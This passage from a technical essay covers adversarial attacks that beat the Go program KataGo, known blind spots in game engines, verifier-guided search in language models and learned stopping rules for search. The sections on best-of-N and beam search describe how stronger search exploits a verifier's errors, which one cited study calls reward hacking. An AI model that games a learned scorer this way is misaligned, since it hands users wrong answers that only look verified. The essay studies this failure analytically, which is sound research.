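| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost nearly three quarters of the games at that budget. With only 50 games at each of the two largest budgets, the difference between loss rates of 82 and 72 per cent could be chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large to be chance.

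Some of the fall in the attacker's win rate may have little to do with KataGo judging positions better. The attacker's search modelled KataGo as playing directly from its prior, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues also note that a program that searches more might create fewer rings without getting better at judging them.

### Is a billion visits enough?

In principle, enough search must find the right move, because Go is finite and MCTS converges on the best move with unlimited visits. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they measured how much search it takes.

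Their Go expert took games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then let KataGo search these positions for longer, and did the same for six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

| Visits | Correct, ten selected positions | Correct, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
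| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo also solved the last of the six traps, at 2.5 million visits but not at one million. More search is enough to solve these positions, and the search budgets are practical.

However, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times the search that programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

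By the earlier estimate for neglected moves, with the same constants, a billion visits are enough to try any move with a prior above about one in 100,000, so in these failures the program probably tried the correct move. It more likely failed to discover that its preferred move loses, which requires following the attacker's capture to the end. In a sample of games that KataGo lost with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, so the attacker had to find about four moves. A billion visits would follow that line about 100,000 times if each of the four moves had a prior of 10 per cent, but only about ten times if each had a prior of 1 per cent.

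The search budget the defender needs also rises when the attacker trains against more search. The average distance to capture was only 6.4 moves in games from an earlier attacker, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The later attacker seems to have learned to set traps that take longer to close. Further training can thus put the capture beyond the defender's horizon again, even after more search has extended it.

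The win rates also allow a very crude extrapolation. Between one million and ten million visits, the attacker's share of wins fell by 10 points. If each further tenfold increase had the same effect, KataGo would need about seven more to win nearly every game. That is 10<sup>14</sup> visits per move, so each move would take more than a thousand years at the speed given above. The real curve could bend either way, but no plausible hardware would make the search ten million times faster.

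### Human players and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 visits per move.

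The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves, and a person can learn a general plan for exploiting it. Other players have since used rings to beat programs besides KataGo, namely ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It had to predict their moves with KataGo's network, so these low rates measure how well this attacker transfers, and Pelrine's wins are better evidence about the blind spot itself.

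### Three defences

Training on the positions that cause the trouble largely stopped the original attack, but not a retrained version of it. In December 2022 Wu began to start 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many of which he had edited by hand. Within months the original attacker could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against an updated network from May 2023. It won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent when KataGo used 100,000. The attacker still captured rings, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

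In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This let them check Wu's suggestion that the ring problem might come from a local method of judging groups.

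All three defences stopped or greatly weakened existing attackers, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. The table gives the results when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defended program | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
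| Transformer network | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by FAR.AI, the institute where several of the researchers worked. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each program faced a different attacker with a different amount of training. The transformer was also a weaker player than KataGo, reaching the level of top humans only at about 32,000 visits. Still, its result shows that convolution alone isn't the cause. Self-play training is therefore the main suspected cause, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that it could be deep learning more generally.

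Search helped more against some attacks than others, and ring attacks remained the most effective as the search budget grew. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another attack, unrelated to rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones, which a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and won less often with more visits.

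The successful attacks differed in the shape and size of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned the particular rings they trained on much better than the general rule that a surrounded ring can run out of liberties.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs of this type remain imperfect. A contributor called hzy, working with the company ZhiziGo, trained strong new networks that appeared on KataGo's website in March and April 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against attackers trained to beat them, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

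A public match in July 2026 provides little evidence about these blind spots. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He seems to have won by playing well rather than by exploiting a blind spot. Before the match he said that clever moves could lure AlphaGo's generation of programs into mistakes but that "now you have to meet it with skill", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. KataGo could reportedly search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to the same newspaper's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If a variation means a visit, that is far below the search budgets at which the 2022 network lost to rings. Shin needed two extra stones to win at ordinary Go, whereas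 Pelrine had given a KataGo program nine stones and still beaten it with a ring.

### Other blind spots in Go and chess

KataGo's main fault here is in its evaluator, and the prior and the length of the capture keep search from correcting it. Other known failures combine these causes in different proportions.

The most famous example is AlphaGo's reply to Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game of their 2016 match, the only game Lee won. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000. With the constants used earlier, a move with that prior gets its first visit after 11 million simulations, so the low prior left AlphaGo largely unprepared for the move. The value network was also at fault. It estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent when AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only around move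 87. By then, several new searches, each starting closer to the consequences, had failed to expose the mistake.

Depth is the main obstacle in a *ladder*, one of the first tactics a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it in the only way possible, and the same threat arises again one step further along the diagonal. This can go on for dozens of moves until the chase meets the edge of the board or another stone, which decides the outcome. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Each step offers almost no real choice, but the prior still gives some probability to other moves, and the effect compounds with depth. If the search gives the right move 70 per cent of the visits at every ply, it needs about 1.6 million simulations for one to reach the end of a 40-ply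 ladder. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' observation that Go programs still made the error with thousands of simulations per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by adding a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network, but a programmer can do this only for a weakness that someone has already identified.

Leela Chess Zero failed in a similar way on a chess puzzle with a forced checkmate. *Chess AI* reports that the engine searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. The winning first move had a prior of 7.4 per cent, against 15.8 per cent for a rival that received 92.5 per cent of the search. Despite its low prior, the winning move still received about 4.4 million positions. The harder problem was a later move, where the winning side has to sacrifice a bishop when it is already behind in material. The evaluator rates that sacrifice as a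 loss until the search reaches the mate. At the end of the search, Leela gave the winning first move a 4.9 per cent chance of success.

For positions with few pieces left, a chess program can avoid such errors by consulting an endgame database, which stores the exact result of each position. Plaat explains that programmers usually compute these databases by working backwards from the end of the game. Leela can also use them. Once its search reaches a position in the database, it can use the stored result instead of the network's estimate and doesn't need to search further from there.

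In a chess fortress, the error comes almost entirely from the evaluator. If the network overrates every position inside the fortress, there is no refutation for the search to find. A draw claim would eventually expose the error, because a player can make one after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away. With ten legal moves in each position, a search to that depth must evaluate about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> leaf positions, even with perfect alpha-beta pruning. A program can reduce the work by recognising repeated positions, but a pawn move by the stronger side restarts the 50-move count.

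The children's game of Nim is harder still for a learned evaluator, although its solution is simple. Players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The player to move loses if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones, and wins otherwise. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. If any one of these heaps had one object fewer, the player to move would win.

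Neighbouring positions in Nim therefore give almost no guidance about each other, and a player who can't see one heap usually can't tell who is winning. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs learned Nim on small boards but that their progress slowed dramatically as the boards grew. It also identified chess positions in which Leela has trouble finding the winning move because the result similarly depends on whether some count is odd or even. In Nim, the evaluator and the prior both fail because neither has a partial pattern to learn from, so the search has to reach the end of the game without their guidance. That is easy on a small board, but fifteen heaps of seven objects allow about 35 trillion positions, far too many for an unguided search. A person who knows the rule can still pick the right move with pencil and paper.

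## Search guided by learned verifiers in language models

Language models can also combine search with a learned evaluator. In a maths problem, a partial solution is a position, the next reasoning step is a move, and the model's probabilities for that step serve as the policy prior. The evaluator is a *verifier*, a learned model that scores answers. Verifiers called outcome reward models score only complete answers, while process reward models also score each step.

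A learned verifier can only estimate whether a complete solution to a maths problem is correct, whereas a checkmate gives a chess search an exact value. A search guided by a verifier can therefore reach complete solutions and still choose an incorrect one.

The simplest method is *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes *N* complete answers independently, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

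*Step-level beam search* uses the verifier's scores before solutions are complete. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe a version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. With a budget of 16, the model could write 16 first steps, the program would keep the four with the highest scores, and the model would write four continuations of each. The selection and continuation would repeat until the solutions were complete, and the verifier would then help choose among them.

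*Tree search* is often a form of MCTS. It is expensive because every new position requires the model to write another step.

### A ceiling that sampling cannot raise

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The program samples until the verifier accepts an answer or the budget runs out. Each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of producing an accepted correct answer and an 8 per cent chance of producing an accepted wrong one.

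| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 13.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 20.9% | 26.9% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 26.5% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 71.1% | 28.4% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Accuracy levels off at 0.20/0.28, or 71.4 per cent. For a model with accuracy *p* and a verifier with false-positive rate *f*, the ceiling is

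$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would raise the ceiling to 96 per cent. More attempts would not raise it at all.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used unit tests as verifiers, which check a program's outputs on a few inputs. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, and for some of them the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

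The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also rose with the number of attempts, because easy tasks get accepted solutions early and later attempts go to hard ones. Suppose that attempts are independent, that half the tasks are easy, with a 50 per cent chance of a correct program per attempt, and that half are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. Suppose also that the tests pass 10 per cent of wrong programs. Then 23 per cent of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt per task, and half are wrong with unlimited attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is three attempts.

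Stroebl and colleagues penalized a wrong program four times as much as they rewarded a correct one. Under that scoring, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they counted computation as free. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and the false-positive rate rose much more slowly for some models than for others.

### When the highest score is wrong

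In best-of-N sampling, the verifier ranks the sampled answers, and accuracy can fall as the sample grows. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct and score 0.8, 59 per cent are wrong and score 0.2, and 1 per cent are wrong but score 1.0. Best-of-N returns a wrong answer whenever the sample contains one that scores 1.0, and larger samples are more likely to contain one.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a correct answer |
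|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy. Without constants and a logarithm, it is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here *C* measures how rarely the model writes good answers, and is 10 if a tenth of its answers are good. *ε* is the verifier's root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. The term *C*/*N* shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The term *ε*√*N* grows because the verifier can have large errors on rare answers even when its average error is small, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of them. For example, an *ε* of 0.05 might mean an error of 0.5 on one answer in 100 and none on the rest,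 and a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including such an answer. With *C* = 10 and *ε* = 0.01, the simplified bound is lowest at about 160 samples. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow with √*N*.

Their correction limits how far the program can raise an answer's probability above the one the model gives it. The program samples answers and uses their scores to set a threshold *λ* so that the final probabilities add up to 1. It drops answers that score below *λ* and multiplies the probability of each of the others by (score − *λ*)/*β*, where *β* sets how cautious the program is.

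In the example, *β* = 0.125 gives *λ* = 0.5. The program returns correct answers 96 per cent of the time, 2.4 times as often as the model writes them, and overrated answers 4 per cent of the time, 4 times as often as the model writes them. Once the sample is large enough to estimate *λ* and apply these weights, adding more answers does not change the result.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 samples per question on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the unaided answers of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

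| Verifier | Parameters | Best-of-N | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The correction clearly helped only with the weakest verifier, even at the best *β* the researchers found. Using a better verifier made much more difference than changing the selection rule.

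Later studies find that best-of-N can get worse as *N* grows, though not on every task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the problem on some datasets but not others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into actions, where larger samples favoured candidates with overly optimistic scores. Choosing candidates at random, with a preference for high scores, helped only modestly.

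### Pruning unfinished solutions

Beam search uses the verifier to score solutions that are far from finished. A correct solution may start with a substitution that makes an equation look more complicated, just as the winning line in the chess puzzle contained a sacrifice that Leela's network rated as a loss. If the verifier scores such a step too low, beam search discards it permanently, whereas MCTS can return to it later.

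Snell and colleagues compared beam search and best-of-N on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using a version of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers, and it often fell behind. They also divided the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them without help. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level neither made much progress.

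Some of the solutions that beam search found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the verifier overrated both kinds. The best-of-N method in this comparison had some protection against such errors because it added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. A single overrated solution with a score of 0.95 would lose to three matching solutions with scores of 0.6 each.

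Snell and colleagues also tried looking further ahead. To score a step, they had the model write up to three more steps and the verifier score the result. This generally did worst for a given budget. By their accounting, three extra steps quadruple the computation, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates, and the result isn't clear evidence of lookahead pathology. But they also suspected that a stronger search exploits the verifier's errors more.

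In some cases, choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best choice also depends on the language model and the verifier. With a well-chosen method, a one-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH problems, so guided search can be very useful despite these failures.

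Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied pruning separately from the final choice by counting a problem as solved if any completed solution was correct. The table shows how many percentage points beam search with DeepSeekMath 7B gained or lost compared with the same number of independent samples.

| Difficulty of MATH problems | 1 completed solution | 32 completed solutions |
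|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Beam search had an advantage in the comparison because it generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. Yu and colleagues found that in 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, the model had generated one or more workable partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had kept none of them.

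A small chance of discarding every workable path at each step adds up. If a solution has ten steps, and the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one workable path at each step, the search succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. This is much better than a single attempt by a model that solves the problem 5 per cent of the time, but 32 independent attempts by that model would include a correct solution 81 per cent of the time. A wider beam makes a workable path more likely to survive, but Yu and colleagues still found a large gap between the verifier and perfect selection when they kept 16 paths.

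In Yu and colleagues' experiments, beam search fell furthest behind independent sampling on hard problems, whereas in Snell and colleagues' experiments it did badly on easy ones. One likely reason is that Snell and colleagues scored only the answer finally chosen, so independent sampling got no credit for a rare correct answer that the verifier failed to pick. Yu and colleagues gave full credit for such answers. The studies also used different models and verifiers.

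Yu and colleagues found that selecting partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised the success rate of the selection step by about 2 to 12 points. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result raised it by about 2 to 6 points. The same verifier scored both partial and completed solutions, so it was apparently more reliable on completed ones, much as a chess evaluator is more reliable on quiet positions.

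Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, support this account with a mathematical analysis of noisy step scores. A single overrated dead end can ruin a search that keeps one path, whereas a search that keeps eight fails only if eight dead ends outrank every workable path. Keeping more paths gives less protection when the verifier overrates similar dead ends together. Their remedy keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, and they report average gains of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary guided search.

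Another approach is to prune without the learned verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that ranks partial answers by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. This can take far less computation than sampling answers independently. If a correct answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, independent sampling needs about a million attempts on average to produce it, whereas beam search only has to find and keep one correct token at a time.

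However, their guarantee assumes that the beginning of the correct answer is always more probable than any other beginning of the same length. In that case, choosing the most probable token at each step would already produce the correct answer. The guarantee doesn't cover correct answers whose beginning is, at some point, less probable than an alternative of the same length.

### Exact checkers

More search keeps helping when a program can check answers exactly. A *proof assistant* checks every step of a formal proof and accepts only valid proofs, so its false-positive rate is zero and the ceiling in the earlier formula rises to 100 per cent. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of success in 1,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000. As Stroebl and colleagues note, a checker that rejects some valid proofs does less harm, since the program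 can keep sampling. The main limit is then how often the model writes a valid proof at all. (The formal statement must also match the original problem, which the proof assistant can't check.)

Unit tests are exact only if passing them is the whole task. Yu and colleagues group code generation with theorem proving as areas where finding one correct solution is enough, but Stroebl and colleagues found false positives, which show that this depends on how thorough the tests are.

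An exact checker at the end can't recover a solution that beam search has already dropped. Yu and colleagues' results show what a program with a perfect final check would achieve, and guided search still fell behind. Learned scores are safer when used only to decide which complete answers to check first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies this arrangement, in which a reward model ranks answers and a resource-intensive but decisive check accepts or rejects them. An overrated answer then wastes a check but does not become the final answer.

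### No opponent and often no backup

In text problems, the program makes every choice, so no opponent offsets its tendency to pick answers that the verifier overrates. But one correct solution is enough, because no opponent can refute it.

Best-of-N and beam search also have no backup, meaning that they select answers or partial answers without using later scores to revise the values of earlier steps. Beal's and Nau's calculations therefore do not apply. When best-of-N gets worse with a larger sample, this is not lookahead pathology in the strict sense, because it is comparing a larger number of complete answers without looking further ahead.

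Joo and Klabjan cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and co-workers, which found that tree search with a process reward model could do worse than best-of-N and that the gap grew with search depth. Cinquin and co-workers attributed this to inaccurate step scores, so the finding doesn't show that the backup rule caused the poorer performance.

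## Learned rules for where to search deeper and when to stop

Quiescence search uses a hand-written rule to decide whether the estimate at a position is stable enough to use or the program should keep computing. In chess, the rule can check for captures, because they cause most sudden changes in the score. Programs can also learn such a rule from data, and neural networks can learn a similar rule for how many steps of internal computation to run before giving an answer.

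### The value of a computation

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general rule that a program should stop computing when no computation has a positive value. They defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the improvement includes whatever the program gains from continuing in the best way afterwards, and the penalty includes those later computations too.

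Suppose White can play A, which is worth +0.5 pawns for certain, or B, which the program estimates at +0.3. B leads to an unresolved exchange, and a deeper search will show that it is worth either +1.3 or −0.7, with equal probability. Without the search, White plays A and gets 0.5. If the program searches first, White plays B half the time for 1.3 and A the other half for 0.5, an average of 0.9. The search improves the decision by 0.4 pawns. If the time it takes is worth 0.1 pawns, the value of the computation is 0.3, and the program should search.

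Now suppose the estimate for B is −2, and the search will find either −1 or −3. The estimate is just as unstable as before, but White plays A whatever the result, so the search wastes 0.1 pawns. An unstable estimate is worth resolving only if the result could change the decision. Quiescence search partly applies this rule by using alpha-beta bounds to drop positions that can no longer affect the choice of move. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) works out exactly when gaining information is equivalent to improving the decision.

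The value of a computation is hard to calculate because it depends on everything the program might compute later. The simplest approximation assumes that the program can perform only one more computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, call this the myopic policy and show that it tends to stop too early. For example, suppose move A is worth +1.5 pawns and move B is worth 0 on average, with two unresolved exchanges that are each equally likely to add or subtract 1. Resolving one exchange puts B at +1 or −1, both below A, so the myopic policy stops. But a quarter of the time both exchanges favour White and B is worth +2, so resolving them gains 0.125 pawns on average. If each computation carries a penalty of 0.02 pawns, continuing is worthwhile, because the program can stop after a bad first result and the average penalty is then only 0.03.

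The horizon effect creates the same difficulty. If a delayed loss is two plies beyond the horizon, searching one ply deeper doesn't change the result, so the extra search seems worthless. Berliner objected to Greenblatt's two-ply check on similar grounds.

Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how long an ideal program computes. Its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example this is 0.4/0.1, or four. The limit applies only to the average, and a particular decision can take much longer. Suppose one move wins half the time, and simulations of another move win either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Whenever wins and losses are level, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, and the program is back where it started. (The paper gives this probability as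 1/3.)

Ordinary MCTS has no such stopping rule. Its selection formula, UCB1, suits gambling, where every trial of a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that UCB1 therefore explores low-rated moves too little, and their own selection rules did better in Go. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), earlier researchers got significant improvements by applying the value of information only at the root. Better approximations take much more computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) takes later computations into account but concedes that the extra work limits the method's immediate practical use. Most game programs use faster substitutes, some of them learned from earlier searches.

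### Predicting a deep search from a shallow one

*ProbCut*, which Buro (1995) introduced and applied to Othello, uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one. If *v*′ is the shallow score and *v* the deep score, the method assumes that

$$v = a v' + b + e$$

where *e* is a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The programmer searches thousands of positions to both depths and fits *a*, *b* and *s* by linear regression. During a game, the program runs the shallow search first. It skips the deep search if the deep score would very probably reach beta, the bound at which alpha-beta abandons a position. The condition is

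$$v' \ge \frac{z s + \beta - b}{a}$$

where *z* sets the required confidence. A *z* of 1 corresponds to 84 per cent and 1.5 to 93 per cent. A matching condition applies to scores below alpha.

In *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*, Jiang and Buro fitted the formula for the chess engine Crafty. For predicting an eight-ply score from a four-ply score in the middlegame, *a* was 1.02 and *s* was 0.82 pawns. With *b* and beta at zero, the program skips the deep search when the shallow score is at least 0.80 pawns at a *z* of 1, or 1.2 pawns at a *z* of 1.5. The stricter setting did not make the engine faster. The method depends on quiescence search, because a shallow score from the middle of an exchange predicts the deep score badly.

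A version with several pairs of depths scored 59.4 per cent against the original Crafty over 64 games. That was the best of six settings of the middlegame threshold, so it probably overstates the gain, but the six settings averaged 57 per cent over 384 games, which still suggests a real improvement. Crafty already used null-move pruning, which cuts many of the same positions. ProbCut made a larger difference in Othello, where null-move pruning does not work because having to move is often a disadvantage. Logistello, an Othello program that used ProbCut, beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997 (Buro, *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, 2000).

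In about one chess position in 1,000, the four-ply search missed a checkmate that the eight-ply search found. Jiang and Buro left these positions out of the regression because engines represent checkmate by an arbitrary large number. This is reasonable for fitting a line, but it leaves the rare, decisive disagreements between searches out of *s*. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.82 pawns gives practically no chance of an error of ten pawns, although missing a checkmate is a far larger error than that.

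### Spending depth on likely moves

A program can also decide how deeply to search a line based on how likely players are to follow it. *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability* (Tsuruoka, Yokoyama and Chikayama, 2002) applied this idea to shogi. It sorted moves into categories, such as checks and recaptures, and used 600 professional games to measure how often players chose a move from each category when one was available. The *realization probability* of a position is the product of these probabilities along the path from the root. The program stops searching a line when this product falls below a threshold.

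With a threshold of 1 in 2,048, a line ends after six plies if each move has a probability of 25 per cent, and after two if each move is a capture that loses material, with a probability of 2 per cent. Recaptures that win material have probabilities of up to 89 per cent, so they use very little of the search depth. The program thus learns from game records to continue through exchanges, which quiescence search does by a fixed rule.

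Tsuruoka and colleagues found that this method creates a horizon effect. An unlikely move uses up so much depth that the search soon stops, and a program in a bad position will tend to choose such a move because the search doesn't reach its consequences. They therefore search a move again whenever it appears to be the best so far, this time treating its probability as 50 per cent. In the example, the first search can follow a 2 per cent move for three further plies at 25 per cent each, and the second can follow it for six. Their program, Gekisashi, scored 71 per cent against a version with a conventional search and the same thinking time.

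The second search catches bad moves that looked good in the shallow search, but the program can still miss good moves that looked bad. *Enhanced Realization Probability Search* (Winands and Björnsson, 2008) measured this weakness in Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces. Adding realization probabilities to a world-class program gave it a 62.5 per cent score against the original over 600 games. But when both versions tried to solve 286 positions with a forced win, the new version solved 130 and the original solved 186. When a winning move from an unlikely category looked poor in the shallow search, the new version never examined it again.

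Winands and Björnsson then limited how much the program could reduce the search depth of the first few moves in its ordering. When the first search of a move was much shallower than the full second search, they added one of intermediate depth, to save time on weak moves that only looked promising. This version scored 72.2 per cent against the original.

The policy prior in AlphaZero-style programs does the same job, but it comes from a network instead of move categories. With 800 simulations and moves that all look equally good, the search follows a line in which every move has a prior of 0.5 for about nine plies before the expected number of visits drops below one. If only the first move's prior is lowered to 0.01, the search follows the line for about four plies. Unlike a fixed probability, the prior has less effect as the search learns more about a move's value.

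### Learning when a tree search can stop

In most Go positions, an AlphaZero-style program needs little search to find the move it would choose after a long search. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, ran such a program for 6,400 simulations per position and recorded when its choice of move settled. In more than 62 per cent of positions, the network's first evaluation was enough. The choice settled after 692 simulations on average, so a perfect stopping rule would have saved about 89 per cent of the simulations.

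They count a search as settled after *n* simulations if every move it would choose from then on is nearly as good as its final choice, judged by the values at the end of the full search. They trained two networks to predict whether a search had settled. The first takes only the position as input and can cancel the search before it starts. The second also takes data on the search's progress, including each move's share of the visits and the average and spread of its values. These figures cover both the whole search so far and its most recent half, so the network can detect when visits are moving to a different move. The program runs the second network at fixed checkpoints and continues searching unless the predicted chance of a change is very small.

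Lan and colleagues tested the rules mainly in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The table shows results against an opponent that used 1,600 simulations per move.

| Information used to decide when to stop | Average simulations per move | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prior of the favourite move | 925 | 48.6% |
| Network that sees the position | 801 | 49% |
| The same, plus a network that sees the search at 800 simulations | 591 | 48.5% |

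The program with both networks used 37 per cent of the simulations and played almost as well as its opponent. It could also use the saved time on the moves that needed it. When the limit rose to 4,000 simulations per move but the average stayed at about 1,600, the program won 61.4 per cent of its games against a version that used 1,600 for every move.

When the program used only the policy prior to decide when to stop, and its average number of simulations fell below about 40 per cent of the full search, it did worse than a program that shortened every search equally. Lan and colleagues think it stopped too early in a few critical positions and lost games that later searches couldn't save. They aimed for a rule that would continue the search in more than 96 per cent of the positions that need it. At 96 per cent, a game with ten such positions would contain at least one premature stop about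 a third of the time.

### Halting inside a neural network

A *recurrent network* applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run for more steps without needing more weights. Alex Graves showed how such a network could learn when to stop in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). After step *n*, an extra unit reads the network's internal state *s<sub>n</sub>* and produces a halting score between 0 and 1. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) writes the score as

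$$h_n = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W s_n + b)$$

where *W* and *b* are learned. The network stops at the first step *N* where the scores add up to at least 1 − *ε*, with *ε* a small constant. The last step gets whatever weight is left over:

$$R = 1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

The final output is the average of the outputs at each step, weighted by *h<sub>n</sub>* for the earlier steps and *R* for the last.

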